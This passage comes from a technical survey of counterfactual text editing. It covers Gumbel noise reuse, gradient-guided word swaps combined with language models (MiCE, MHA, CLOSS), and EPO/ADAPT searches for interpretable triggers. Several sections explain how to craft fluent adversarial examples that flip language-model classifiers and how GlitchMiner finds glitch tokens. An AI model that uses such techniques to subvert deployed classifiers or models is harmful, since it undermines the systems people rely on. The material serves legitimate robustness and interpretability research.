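Suppose a model is writing a negative review and has reached "The acting is". It chooses among three words, whose noise values are 0.4 for "wooden", 0.2 for "fine" and 0.9 for "superb". The table shows each word's probability and total under the original prompt and two changed ones.

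| Prompt | wooden | fine | superb | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review | 0.6, total −0.11 | 0.3, total −1.00 | 0.1, total −1.40 | wooden |
| Slightly milder | 0.5, total −0.29 | 0.3, total −1.00 | 0.2, total −0.71 | wooden |
| Much more positive | 0.2, total −1.21 | 0.4, total −0.72 | 0.4, total −0.02 | superb |

The modest change leaves "wooden" in place, and the larger one replaces it. With fresh noise, the second prompt would give "wooden" only half the time, but with noise that produced "wooden" under the first prompt, it does so 83 percent of the time. For the third prompt, the figures are 20 and 33 percent. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that reusing the noise always raises the probability of the original token.

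The idea comes from medicine. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used a simulator of patients with sepsis to estimate what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment policy. They proved that the trick has a property they call counterfactual stability. Outcome *j* can replace the observed outcome *i* only if its probability has grown by a larger factor:

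$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Other samplers can break this rule. A common one divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one outcome's probability, and picks the outcome whose segment contains a random number. If four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, the random number 0.4 selects the second. If the probabilities change to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the same number selects the third, although the third outcome has become less likely and the second is as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't show which sampler describes the real world. This is a serious problem for claims about patients but a small one for editing, where the aim is only to produce a similar text.

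In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) applied this method to text. After Llama 3 wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original within a few words. With the original noise, the second sentence was identical, but the ending changed from Lyra losing everything to Maeve getting her lost love back. In a larger test, they replaced one random token in answers to 2,000 questions. Reusing the noise gave continuations closer to the originals than fresh noise did on both models they tried.

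They could store the noise because a model had written the original. When a person has written it, the noise has to be inferred. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this by running a language model over the text and drawing, at each position, noise that would have made it choose the word that is actually there. For "wooden" in the example:

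1. Draw a total for "wooden" from the standard Gumbel distribution, say 0.5. Its log-probability is −0.51, so its noise is 0.5 + 0.51 = 1.01.
2. Draw totals for the other words from Gumbel distributions centred according to their own log-probabilities but cut off at 0.5, so that neither can win. Say these are −0.8 for "fine" and −1.4 for "superb".
3. Subtract the log-probabilities, which gives noise of 0.40 and 0.90.
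4. Change the condition and write the text again with this noise.

One could also draw noise at random until it selects "wooden", but a word with a probability of 0.001 would take a thousand attempts on average.

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model itself to see the side effects of altering it. One alteration was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Before it, a sentence said the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre; afterward, the sentence had Rome, 1108 and Pope Hadrian instead. Of 75 such sentences, 45 percent still placed the Louvre in Paris. Many of the others changed more than the city, because each new word alters the probabilities of all the words after it. Reusing the same noise slows this drift but doesn't stop it.

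### Gumbel Machine

*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) turns noise reuse into an editing method. It is meant to rewrite a student's text so that it would earn a given score on one criterion, such as organisation or wording, while still resembling the original. The method recovers the noise from the student's text, changes the score in the prompt and generates a new text using the recovered noise multiplied by a factor β. This factor sets how strongly the original influences the new text. At β = 0 the model always takes its most likely token, and at β = 1 it uses the noise in full. The main experiments used β = 0.1 for short summaries by schoolchildren and β = 0.05 for essays by university students learning English.

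McNichols and colleagues also trained the writing model, first on student texts and then on pairs of texts in which only one had the wanted score. They compared the trained model with three prompts for models without this training. One requested minimal edits, one added examples of each score, and one followed the identify-and-replace steps from Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues' *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*.

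In the table, the first number is similarity to the original, measured by edit distance, where 1 means identical. The second is agreement between the requested score and the score given by a GPT-4.1-mini judge, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

| Model and method | Summaries | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, minimal edit | 0.31, 0.18 | 0.31, 0.19 |
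| Llama 8B, with examples | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.26 |
| Llama 8B, identify and replace | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.31, 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, trained, no reused noise | 0.32, 0.69 | 0.22, 0.61 |
| Llama 8B, Gumbel Machine | 0.39, 0.67 | 0.48, 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with examples | 0.36, 0.60 | 0.42, 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, identify and replace | 0.55, 0.43 | 0.48, 0.41 |

Gumbel Machine looks far better than the prompts on the same model. The fourth row shows that its success in reaching the score comes from the training. The noise makes the edits more similar to the originals, with almost no loss of agreement on summaries but a loss of a third on essays. Sonnet, a larger commercial model, roughly matches Gumbel Machine on essays without any training for the task.

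The noise also depends on the prompt, which includes the student's text. In a test on untrained Llama with β = 1, similarity was 0.61 with that text in the prompt and 0.33 without it, about the same as for the minimal-edit prompt. One likely reason is that the method stores noise by position. If the rewrite inserts a word early on, the noise that favoured "wooden" as the fourth word still applies to the fourth word, where a different word now belongs.

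Four people with experience teaching English compared Gumbel Machine's rewrites of 50 summaries with those from the minimal-edit prompt. Both methods aimed for the top score of 4, and the judge gave each set of rewrites an average of about 3.7. The teachers rated Gumbel Machine's rewrites slightly closer to the originals, at 1.77 against 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 3. In direct comparisons, they judged Gumbel Machine closer 64 times and the prompt closer 39 times, and saw no difference 97 times. They found the two equally useful overall.

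When a teacher judged the Gumbel Machine version closer to the original, the same teacher usually found it more useful too, by 47 to 16. McNichols and colleagues conclude that closeness matters for good feedback. But in those same cases teachers also thought it had improved the text more, by 44 to 17, so they may simply have favoured the version they liked on every question.

In these experiments, the judge scored each rewrite only after the model had finished it. Prompting and infilling likewise use the target model only on finished text. Except for beam search, which tests candidates as it goes, these methods give the language model no information about where the target model's decision boundary lies, and models asked for a minimal edit often stop short of it or go well past it.

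## The case for combining gradients with a language model

Combining gradients with a language model should make up for the weaknesses of each. In the film review, a gradient might rank "superb" as the best replacement for "simply", although "most of the jokes superb fell flat" is ungrammatical. A language model would give "superb" almost no probability there, but its probabilities don't show whether the classifier's label depends on "slow", on "flat" or on something no reader would notice.

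Experiments can test this argument by removing either the gradient or the language model from a combined method. Removing the gradient should make the method fail more often or need larger edits, and removing the language model should make its text worse. Several such experiments roughly matched these predictions, although the gradient sometimes contributes less than other parts of the method. Combined methods differ mainly in which steps use the gradient and which use the language model.

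### Gradients choose the positions, a language model the words

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use gradients only to decide where to edit. Their method, MiCE, begins by training an editor, the gap-filling model T5:

1. Take a training text and compute the gradient of its label's score with respect to each token's embedding.
2. Rank the tokens by the sum of the absolute values in their gradients. A token with gradient (2, −1) scores 3 and ranks above one with (0.5, 0.5), which scores 1.
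3. Mask the highest-ranked tokens. The share to mask is a random number between 20 and 55 percent.
4. Train T5 to restore the missing words with the help of the label, as in CREST.

To make a negative review positive, MiCE masks the highest-ranked tokens, puts the label "positive" in front and has T5 fill the gaps in 15 different ways. The target model then classifies all 15 results. A binary search between 0 and 55 percent looks for the smallest mask that works. It might go like this:

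| Share masked | Does any result flip the label? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5% | yes | mask less |
| 13.8% | no | mask more |
| 20.6% | yes | mask less |
| 17.2% | no | stop after four levels |

Here MiCE would choose the edit with 20.6 percent masked. If no mask works, it keeps the three texts with the highest probability of "positive" and edits those again, for up to three rounds. The binary search relies on larger masks being more likely to succeed. This is plausible but not certain, because T5 fills the gaps at random and sometimes produces degenerate text when the gaps are large.

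On film reviews, almost every version of MiCE that Ross and colleagues tried flipped nearly all the labels, so the useful comparison is the size of the edits:

| Version | Edit distance as a share of length |
|---|---|
| Full method | 17.3% |
| Random instead of gradient-based masks in training | 25.7% |
| No label during editing | 32.7% |
| No training of the editor | 36.0% |

The gradient makes the edits smaller, but telling T5 which label to aim for matters more.

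Gradients are most useful when the target model relies on something unexpected. In one example, a review full of praise ends with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed some of the ending, including the rating, which became "4/10", and the classifier then labeled the review negative. In 902 very small edits that Ross and colleagues examined, MiCE removed or inserted ratings and some other tokens far more often than their frequency would suggest. A person asked to make the review negative would probably have rewritten the praise. On 76 reviews that people had also edited, MiCE changed only 30 percent of the words they had changed.

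MiCE is slow, taking about 15 seconds for a review of 230 tokens. After the first round, each round takes 180 attempts at filling the gaps and 180 forward passes through the target model, but only three backward passes. Most of the computation therefore goes into running the language model and checking its output. MiCE also doesn't test whether part of a successful edit would have been enough.

Benoit Cea (2026) rebuilt MiCE in *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* because the original code depends on an abandoned software library. The new version uses a smaller T5 but still flipped every label in a sample of film reviews, with an edit distance of 14.6 percent, compared with 17.3 percent in the original paper. The two classifiers were different, so the editor may not account for all of the improvement. Benoit Cea also reports a 28-fold speedup, from 1,254 to 44 seconds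 per review. Ross and colleagues had reported 15 seconds, so much of the speedup may be due to the old code running poorly on a newer system.

In the thesis, Benoit Cea also adapts the method to texts that can have several labels at once, such as radiology reports that may mention nodules, cysts or both. The aim is to remove one label rather than swap it for another. Benoit Cea keeps the sign of the gradient, which MiCE's ranking ignores, and reverses the order. This raised the average flip rate over six configurations from 96 to 99 percent, mostly because the rate in one configuration rose from 86 to almost 100 percent. It is unclear why the reversal works, because Benoit Cea writes in one place that it masks the evidence for the unwanted label last and in another that it masks this evidence.

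### A language model judges the proposals

MiCE samples words from a language model and checks the label afterwards. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, build both criteria into the distribution from which they sample. Their method, MHA, gives each text *x* a weight proportional to

$$\pi(x) \propto \mathrm{LM}(x) \cdot C(y' \mid x),$$

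where LM(*x*) is the text's probability under a language model and *C* is the target model's probability for the wanted label. A text has a high weight only if both factors are reasonably high.

Nobody can list all texts and draw from them directly, so MHA uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling by small random steps. From the current text *x*, it proposes a changed text *x′* and accepts the change with probability

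$$\alpha(x' \mid x) = \min\left\{1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\, g(x' \mid x)}\right\}.$$

Here *g(x′ | x)* is the probability of proposing *x′* from *x*. The two *g* terms correct for changes that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other.

Suppose they cancel out. The current text has a language-model probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ and a probability of 0.05 for the wanted label, so their product is 2 × 10⁻²¹.

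| Proposal | LM(*x′*) | *C* | Product | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.40 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | always |
| B | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻²¹ | half the time |

Proposal B makes the text worse overall, but the sampler may still accept it, so MHA could reach "hit home" by way of "hit flat".

The product has no adjustable weight between its two factors. If the wanted label starts with a probability of 0.05, that probability can rise at most 20-fold, while one odd word can easily make a text a thousand times less likely under the language model. The language model therefore has much more influence than the formula suggests.

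MHA goes through the text word by word and proposes replacing, inserting or deleting words. For a replacement, it uses a forward and a backward language model to shortlist 30 words that fit the text on both sides. It then draws one of the 30 with probability proportional to π.

This version is black-box. The white-box version also uses the gradient to make the shortlist. It multiplies each word's score by the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss and the old embedding minus the new one. This similarity is high when the swap moves the embedding in the direction that lowers the loss. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the old token was at (1, 0) and the gradient was (2, −1). HotFlip chose the farthest of the three candidates, at (−2, 2), which has a cosine of 0.99. The candidate at (−1, 1) has a cosine of 1 because the move to it is directly opposite the gradient. Cosine similarity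 ignores distance, so MHA doesn't favor distant words as HotFlip does.

Zhang and colleagues compared both versions with GeneticAttack on film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, measuring success rate, average number of queries and perplexity.

| Method | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | 98.7%, 1,428, 421 | 76.8%, 972, 834 |
| MHA, black-box | 98.7%, 1,372, 386 | 86.6%, 682, 359 |
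| MHA, white-box | 99.9%, 748, 375 | 88.6%, 525, 332 |

The white-box version needed far fewer queries, and on film reviews the sampler accepted 34 percent of its proposals instead of 18 percent. These results suggest that the gradient helps, but some of the improvement may come from proposing only replacements. The white-box version gives up insertions and deletions because a gradient is hard to compute for them. The target models were small recurrent networks with accuracies of 83 and 81 percent, much weaker than BERT.

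Three volunteers ranked the fluency of 20 sentence pairs on which all three methods had succeeded. Black-box MHA had the best average rank, 1.80, followed by GeneticAttack at 1.93. White-box MHA came last at 2.03, although it had the lowest perplexity. The differences are small for 20 examples, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient shifts the shortlist towards less natural words.

Some of MHA's successes on sentence pairs aren't errors by the target model. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second is "a male has a device near his mouth". MHA changed the second sentence to "a man has a device near his home", and the model switched from entailment to neutral, which is the correct label for the new pair. On film reviews, MHA could not change sentiment words or negations, and volunteers judged 97 to 99 percent of a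 small sample to be real adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues also expected fluent examples to be better training data. A classifier can learn to handle gibberish by changing its decision boundary in regions that contain no real sentences, whereas fluent examples should force it to change the boundary near real sentences. The results support this only weakly. Retraining the classifier on white-box MHA's film reviews lowered GeneticAttack's success rate from 98.7 to 92.4 percent, while retraining on GeneticAttack's own examples lowered it to 93.8 percent. White-box MHA still succeeded at least 99.7 percent of the time after every kind of retraining.

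The effect on ordinary accuracy was also small. Adding 250 white-box MHA examples to 10,000 training pairs raised accuracy from 58.9 to 60.0 percent, while adding GeneticAttack's examples gave 58.8. With 100,000 training pairs, MHA's examples raised accuracy from 73.0 to 73.5 percent, and GeneticAttack's raised it to 73.6.

### Optimised embeddings suggest the words

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, let the gradient influence which words the language model proposes. Their method, CLOSS, starts like T-PGD by changing the embeddings freely, without requiring them to match real tokens. It minimises

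$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(E'), y'\big) + \sum_{j} |e'_j - e_j|,$$

where *E′* contains the changed embeddings and CE is the classification loss for the wanted label. The penalty on absolute differences favours changing a few embeddings and leaving the rest alone.

CLOSS takes 30 gradient steps. After each one, it passes the current embeddings through the target model's encoder and then an output layer that predicts words. At every position, it adds the most likely word that isn't already on that position's list of candidates, so each list ends up with 30 words. Training a model as a classifier changes its internal representations, so its original output layer no longer fits them well. Pope and Fern therefore retrain this layer on the 1,000 texts they will edit.

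The next problem is choosing a combination of words. Scoring each swap alone would miss pairs such as "hit home". CLOSS uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory that measures how much a player adds to a team. The players here are swaps and a team's value *V* is the amount by which its swaps together move the target model. With teams of a fixed size, the Shapley value of swap *s* is

$$\mathrm{SV}(s) = \text{average } V \text{ of teams with } s \;-\; \text{average } V \text{ of teams without } s.$$

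This example uses invented values for pairs drawn from three swaps in the film review. "Hit" and "home" together raise the probability of a positive label by 0.60, "brisk" and "home" by 0.25, and "brisk" and "hit" by 0.20.

| Swap | Average with it | Average without it | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat → home | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| fell → hit | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| slow → brisk | 0.225 | 0.60 | −0.375 |

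The two words that work only together rank highest. A real text has too many combinations of swaps to test them all, so CLOSS uses gradients to discard unimportant positions and then tests about 300 random combinations, whatever the length of the text. Each test provides information about every swap in the combination.

A beam search then combines the swaps that have the best Shapley values. It keeps 15 texts at a time, ranks them by the probability of the wanted label minus the share of tokens changed, and stops at the first text that flips the label. In the main experiments, it could change at most 15 percent of the tokens.

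The table shows results against RoBERTa on short film reviews and on QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. The numbers are the failure rate, the share of tokens changed and the perplexity.

| Method | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2%, 3.1%, 72 | 5.1%, 3.3%, 92 |
| HotFlip, default | 37.0%, 6.5%, 145 | 18.8%, 4.7%, 130 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1%, 5.1%, 122 | 3.4%, 4.0%, 125 |
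| BERT-Attack, no similarity filter | 6.3%, 4.4%, 78 | 6.7%, 4.0%, 87 |

CLOSS looks far better than HotFlip with its default settings, which suit letters rather than whole tokens. Pope and Fern tuned HotFlip by widening its beam from 10 to 100 texts and requiring all new versions of the same text to change different positions. This removed most of the gap in success, and on questions the tuned HotFlip failed less often than CLOSS. With only the default for comparison, readers would have credited the language model with gains that come from a better search. The language model does make the results more readable and the edits smaller.

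BERT-Attack, which uses no gradients, comes close to CLOSS on both tasks. But when the target was BERT instead of RoBERTa, BERT-Attack failed on 22 percent of the film reviews, while CLOSS failed on 4 percent. Eight people ranked the grammar of edits to 100 film reviews, and the average ranks were 1.54 for CLOSS, 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for the tuned HotFlip.

The gradient makes CLOSS succeed more often but makes its text less fluent. If the language model proposes words from the original text, without the optimised embeddings, failures on film reviews against RoBERTa rise from 4.2 to 7.3 percent, but perplexity falls from 72 to 63. Without Shapley values, failures rise to 9.4 percent and the edits become almost twice as large, so choosing the right combination of words matters more than optimising the embeddings. In a further test against BERT, a wider beam did not make up for removing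 the Shapley values. CLOSS uses an average of 558 queries per film review, compared with 305 for the tuned HotFlip and 277 for BERT-Attack.

CLOSS can't insert or delete words. It sometimes works around this by turning a sentiment phrase into a non-word, which has much the same effect on the classifier as deleting it.

### One score for effect and fluency

EPO (Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation), the extension of GCG by Thompson and colleagues, looks for a text that maximises

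$$L_\lambda(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, C(x),$$

where *f* is the activation or output score to raise and *C* is the cross-entropy. The gradient covers both terms, so the shortlist of swaps already takes fluency into account.

The difficulty is choosing λ. The right value depends on the target and on how much fluency a reader needs, and neither is easy to know in advance. EPO therefore uses eight values at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10:

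1. Start with eight random texts.
2. Use gradients to make 32 versions of each text, with one token changed in each. This gives 256 candidates.
3. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the candidate with the highest score. The same candidate may win more than once.
4. Repeat from step 2. Every 30 rounds, draw a random λ between 0.67 and 6, keep only the best text for that value and discard the others.

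The restarts in step 4 help the search escape local optima. They make the population worse at first, but within ten rounds the texts are usually better than before at every level of fluency. Step 3 deliberately allows different values of λ to keep the same candidate, since forcing each to keep a different one worked much worse. GCG is the special case with one text and λ = 0.

Thompson and colleagues used EPO to find texts after which the model Pythia-12B predicts "dog". The effect is the raw score of "dog" minus that of the highest-scoring other token, so "dog" is the most likely next token whenever the effect is positive. The table lists five of these texts, with their scores for three values of λ calculated from the published figures.

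| Text | Effect | Perplexity | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 | −2.0 | −5.9 | −44.4 |
| the same, ending in "your" | 0.97 | 91 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −44.1 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1.", then a symbol and "The" | 3.24 | 208 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −50.1 |
| a similar text with fragments of code | 4.57 | 6,718 | 3.7 | −4.2 | −83.6 |
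| "canine reading Bh triv", then stray symbols and "The" | 4.62 | 18,840 | 3.6 | −5.2 | −93.8 |

The best text is the one ending in "startle your" when λ = 10, the "canine" sentence when λ = 1, and the one containing fragments of code when λ = 0.1. A single run with a fixed λ would not have shown how the increase in perplexity needed for a stronger effect changes. Going from an effect of −1.58 to 0.97 raises perplexity by only about a quarter, while the last gain, from 4.57 to 4.62, nearly triples it. With the whole list, a user can decide how much perplexity to accept for a stronger effect.

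The method in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* also adds up effect and fluency, but it measures fluency with a classifier. The aim is to make English sentences harder for translation systems, because the best systems now score almost the same on standard tests. The loss has three parts:

$$L(x) = D(x) + 20\, L_{\text{grammar}}(x) + 50\, L_{\text{cohesion}}(x).$$

*D* is a network's prediction of how well the sentence will be translated, so a low value means a difficult sentence. The grammar term is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the sentence is acceptable, according to a second network trained on sentences labelled by linguists. The two networks share a vocabulary, so their gradients can be added. The cohesion term keeps the candidates similar to each other, but nothing in the loss keeps them similar to the original sentence. A beam search with gradient-based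 shortlists then swaps tokens in 50 candidates at a time.

One variant can only replace whole words with whole words. Another has two phases. The first also allows parts of words, which gives the search more freedom to find difficult text. The second repairs the result by minimising perplexity alone for 40 steps. In a published example, the original is "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first phase changes this to "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today", and the second produces "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today."

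The final sentence is good English, but only "at" and "today" remain from the original. That matters little for a translation test, which only needs difficult sentences, but the sentence would be useless as a counterfactual. The second phase also no longer checks whether the sentence is difficult, so any remaining difficulty is due to chance.

An automatic measure of translation quality fell from 0.93 to 0.82 with the two-phase variant and to 0.86 with the whole-word variant. Simply asking a language model to replace two words lowered it to 0.86 as well. The two-phase sentences had about the same perplexity as the originals, 68 against 69, but people rated their grammar at 2.4 out of 5, against 4.0 for the originals. The whole-word sentences had a higher perplexity, 225, but people rated their grammar at 2.9, better than that of the two-phase sentences. People also rated the translations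 of the two-phase sentences lower than those of the originals, 3.4 against 3.8, though the margins of error overlapped.

The low grammar ratings are surprising because the grammar term has so much weight. Raising the probability of "acceptable" from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 1.08, while the average drop in *D* over the whole procedure was only about 0.3. One explanation is that the first phase passes the candidate with the lowest *D* to the next phase, whatever its grammar score. Another is that the grammar network has weaknesses, so a search that follows its gradient may find nonsense that the network rates as acceptable, just as a search against a sentiment classifier finds "superb fell delightful".

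### Language models suggest larger changes

EPO still changes one token at a time, but many good edits need several changes at once. Graham and colleagues therefore pause the search at regular intervals and use a language model to rewrite the candidates.

EPO-Assist calls GPT-4o every 50 steps. For SAE latents, the prompt lists the current texts in order of activation and requests new ones. Some should be grammatical paraphrases of the best texts, at least one should stay close to the top text, and the rest should test different guesses about what activates the latent. The new texts join the population, and the gradient-based search continues. GPT-4o doesn't receive a description of the latent, or the target word in the story tasks, so it has to infer the goal from the texts the search has produced.

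The choice of helper affects the balance between fluency and effect on the target word. In the story tasks, the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote more fluent sentences, with an average cross-entropy of 5.4 nats instead of 8.5, but their average effect was weaker, at 1.7 instead of 2.2. It seems to have removed some of the odd wording that the gradients had introduced to strengthen that effect.

EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Such a model learns to restore masked tokens anywhere in a text and fills the gaps over several passes, so it can use the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, the method does the following:

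1. Measure how strongly the latent responds at each token.
2. Freeze the 25 percent of tokens with the strongest response.
3. Freeze each of the other tokens with a probability of 25 percent, to preserve some of the sentence structure.
4. Have LLaDA rewrite everything else.

In a text of 36 tokens, EPO-Inpainting freezes nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, and LLaDA rewrites the remaining 20. MiCE does nearly the opposite. It masks the tokens that matter most because its goal is to remove the evidence for the old label, whereas EPO-Inpainting is meant to keep the trigger it has found and build a readable sentence around it.

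The freezing rule may fail when a latent responds at one token because of a word several places earlier. The rule then protects the token where the response appears, but LLaDA may delete the earlier word that caused it. The method also needs a separate score for each token, so it can't be used on the story tasks, where the only score is for the word at the end.

Rewriting adds little to the running time. A call to LLaDA takes half a second and a call to GPT-4o about seven seconds, so a run of 150 steps takes roughly five seconds longer with EPO-Inpainting and up to 20 seconds longer with EPO-Assist. Both variants reached higher activations than plain EPO on most latents.

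ADAPT, the 2026 method by Cardoso and colleagues, uses the language model throughout the search. It needs no outside helper, because the model that contains the latent also suggests the tokens:

1. Run three separate beam searches that build texts from likely next tokens. Unlike BEAST, they can also insert tokens in the middle.
2. Take the best texts from each search, whatever their length, and keep the three groups apart.
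3. In each of 25 rounds, choose one of two kinds of change with equal probability. One is a gradient-guided swap, as in GCG. The other replaces a token with one that the language model considers likely at that position.
4. Keep the two best texts of each group, and give the remaining places to the candidates that improved most on their group's previous best.

Keeping the groups apart stops near-copies of one early success from filling the population. It also gives the user several independent examples of what activates the latent. Mixing changes suggested by the gradient with changes suggested by the language model has a similar purpose, since the language model can suggest useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low.

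ADAPT's fluency penalty starts small and grows. In round *t*, its weight is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where *t*_mid is the round in which the weight rises fastest and *s* sets how sudden the rise is. In the experiments, λ_max was 3. If *t*_mid is 15 and *s* is 0.5, the weight is 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search can therefore look for a strong trigger at the beginning without much regard for fluency and improve the wording later. Users can also set a threshold, so that only text with a cross-entropy above it incurs a penalty.

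ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent of 486 latents. Tests of GCG with a fluency penalty suggest that this advantage comes mostly from ADAPT's better starting texts and its mixture of changes, rather than from its own fluency penalty. When Cardoso and colleagues added a constant penalty to GCG, larger weights led to lower activations. Three people also read the text each method found for 60 latents and rated how easily they could recognise what each latent responds to. A penalty with a weight of 1 made no clear difference to GCG's ratings, while ADAPT's were significantly higher. However, a constant penalty restricts the search from the start, so these results don't show that ADAPT's growing penalty is useless.

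## Does a gradient predict what a word swap will do?

ADAPT takes half its changes from the gradient and half from the language model. Supporters of gradient-guided and gradient-free search disagree mainly about how far to trust the gradient. One view is that it is a usable guide, because a single backward pass ranks every possible swap much better than chance. The other is that a gradient is a local slope, accurate for tiny changes, and that replacing one word with another is too large a change for it to predict well.

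### Why the estimate goes wrong

The swap rule treats the loss as a straight line. Write δ for the new embedding minus the old one. A fuller Taylor expansion is

$$L(e_{\text{old}} + \delta) = L(e_{\text{old}}) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots,$$

where *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, records how the slope itself changes from place to place. The swap rule keeps *g* · δ and drops everything after it. If one token lies twice as far away as another in the same direction, the term that the rule keeps is twice as large, but the second-order term that it drops is four times as large.

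Suppose an embedding is a single number, the old token is at 0, and the goal is to lower the loss *L(x)* = *x*² − 2*x* + 3. The slope at 0 is −2.

| Position of new token | Estimated change, −2*x* | True change, *x*² − 2*x* | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 | 9 |

The estimate ranks the token at 3 first, with a predicted drop of 6, but the loss rises by 3. The error is the square of the distance. Ranking tokens by predicted gain tends to favour those with the largest errors, because the predicted gain keeps growing with distance.

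Whether this ruins the ranking in practice depends on how sharply the loss curves between real tokens, which only experiments can show.

### Searching only nearby tokens

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, blame distance for the poor predictions of earlier gradient methods, which they think compensate by testing large batches of candidates. GlitchMiner looks for glitch tokens, which a language model fails to repeat when asked to. It measures the entropy of the model's answer, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Each step works as follows:

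1. Take the 32 untested tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that of the current token.
2. Use the gradient to estimate the entropy for each.
3. Compute the true entropy for the eight with the highest estimates, and check whether they are glitch tokens.
4. Continue from the one with the highest true entropy.

Across ten language models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner picked were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for Magikarp, an earlier method that picks tokens with unusual embeddings. Magikarp did better on Llama 3.1. GlitchMiner found far fewer glitch tokens when Wu and colleagues let it search the whole vocabulary, and neighbourhoods larger than 32 generally gave worse results. Testing one candidate per step instead of eight made little difference.

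These results would be expected if the estimate fails at a distance, but they could also arise because glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space. A search that stays close to one glitch token may find others even if the gradient contributes nothing. Picking among the 32 neighbours at random would have distinguished the two explanations, but the published ablations don't include this test.

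Staying close would also make editing harder. The nearest neighbours of "slow" may well be "Slow", "slower" and "slowly", none of which would make the film review positive. A word that might, such as "brisk", could easily fall outside the 32.

### Where the improvements rank

Cardoso and colleagues tested the gradient's ranking on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each latent, they took the most and least successful of the six parallel searches in an earlier GCG run. At every step of these searches, they generated 128 candidates from the text that GCG had reached. Half came from gradient shortlists of 1,024 tokens, and half used tokens to which the language model gave high probability. They recorded whether each candidate raised the activation and how highly the gradient had ranked its new token.

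Within the shortlist, the improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranking, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. If the estimate were accurate, the improvements would be concentrated near the top. The highest-ranked tokens did account for a disproportionate share of the total gain, which means that the very good swaps were more often near the top.

The improvements suggested by the language model followed a different pattern. Many ranked near the top by gradient, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, ranked at the very bottom, where GCG would never have tried them. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient estimate has a poor signal-to-noise ratio.

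The gradient may still be useful as a coarse filter. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even the last place on a list of 1,024 is in the top half percent. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, improvements were more common among tokens with better gradient ranks. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because every rank had the same chance of being drawn, whereas the peaks among the language model's suggestions partly reflect which tokens it tends to suggest. The gradient therefore seems to separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but not to rank the promising ones.

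The experiment doesn't show whether the gradient or the language model is the better source of candidates. The published charts show how the improvements from each source were distributed over the ranking, but don't compare how many each source produced.

### How much depends on the starting text

Gradient-guided runs from different starting texts often produce different results, which suggests that the gradient is not a dependable guide. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to "for example", each time from different random tokens. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among texts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats. Only activations above 5 reliably came from phrases about examples, so someone who had done a single unlucky run would have missed what the neuron mainly responds to.

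In Cardoso and colleagues' test of starting texts, text written by a language model beat random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons. These two starting texts had led to the highest and lowest average activations among the six in their main benchmark. That lead is modest for a comparison of the best and worst of six, especially as the latents in the test were a subset of those used to pick the two texts.

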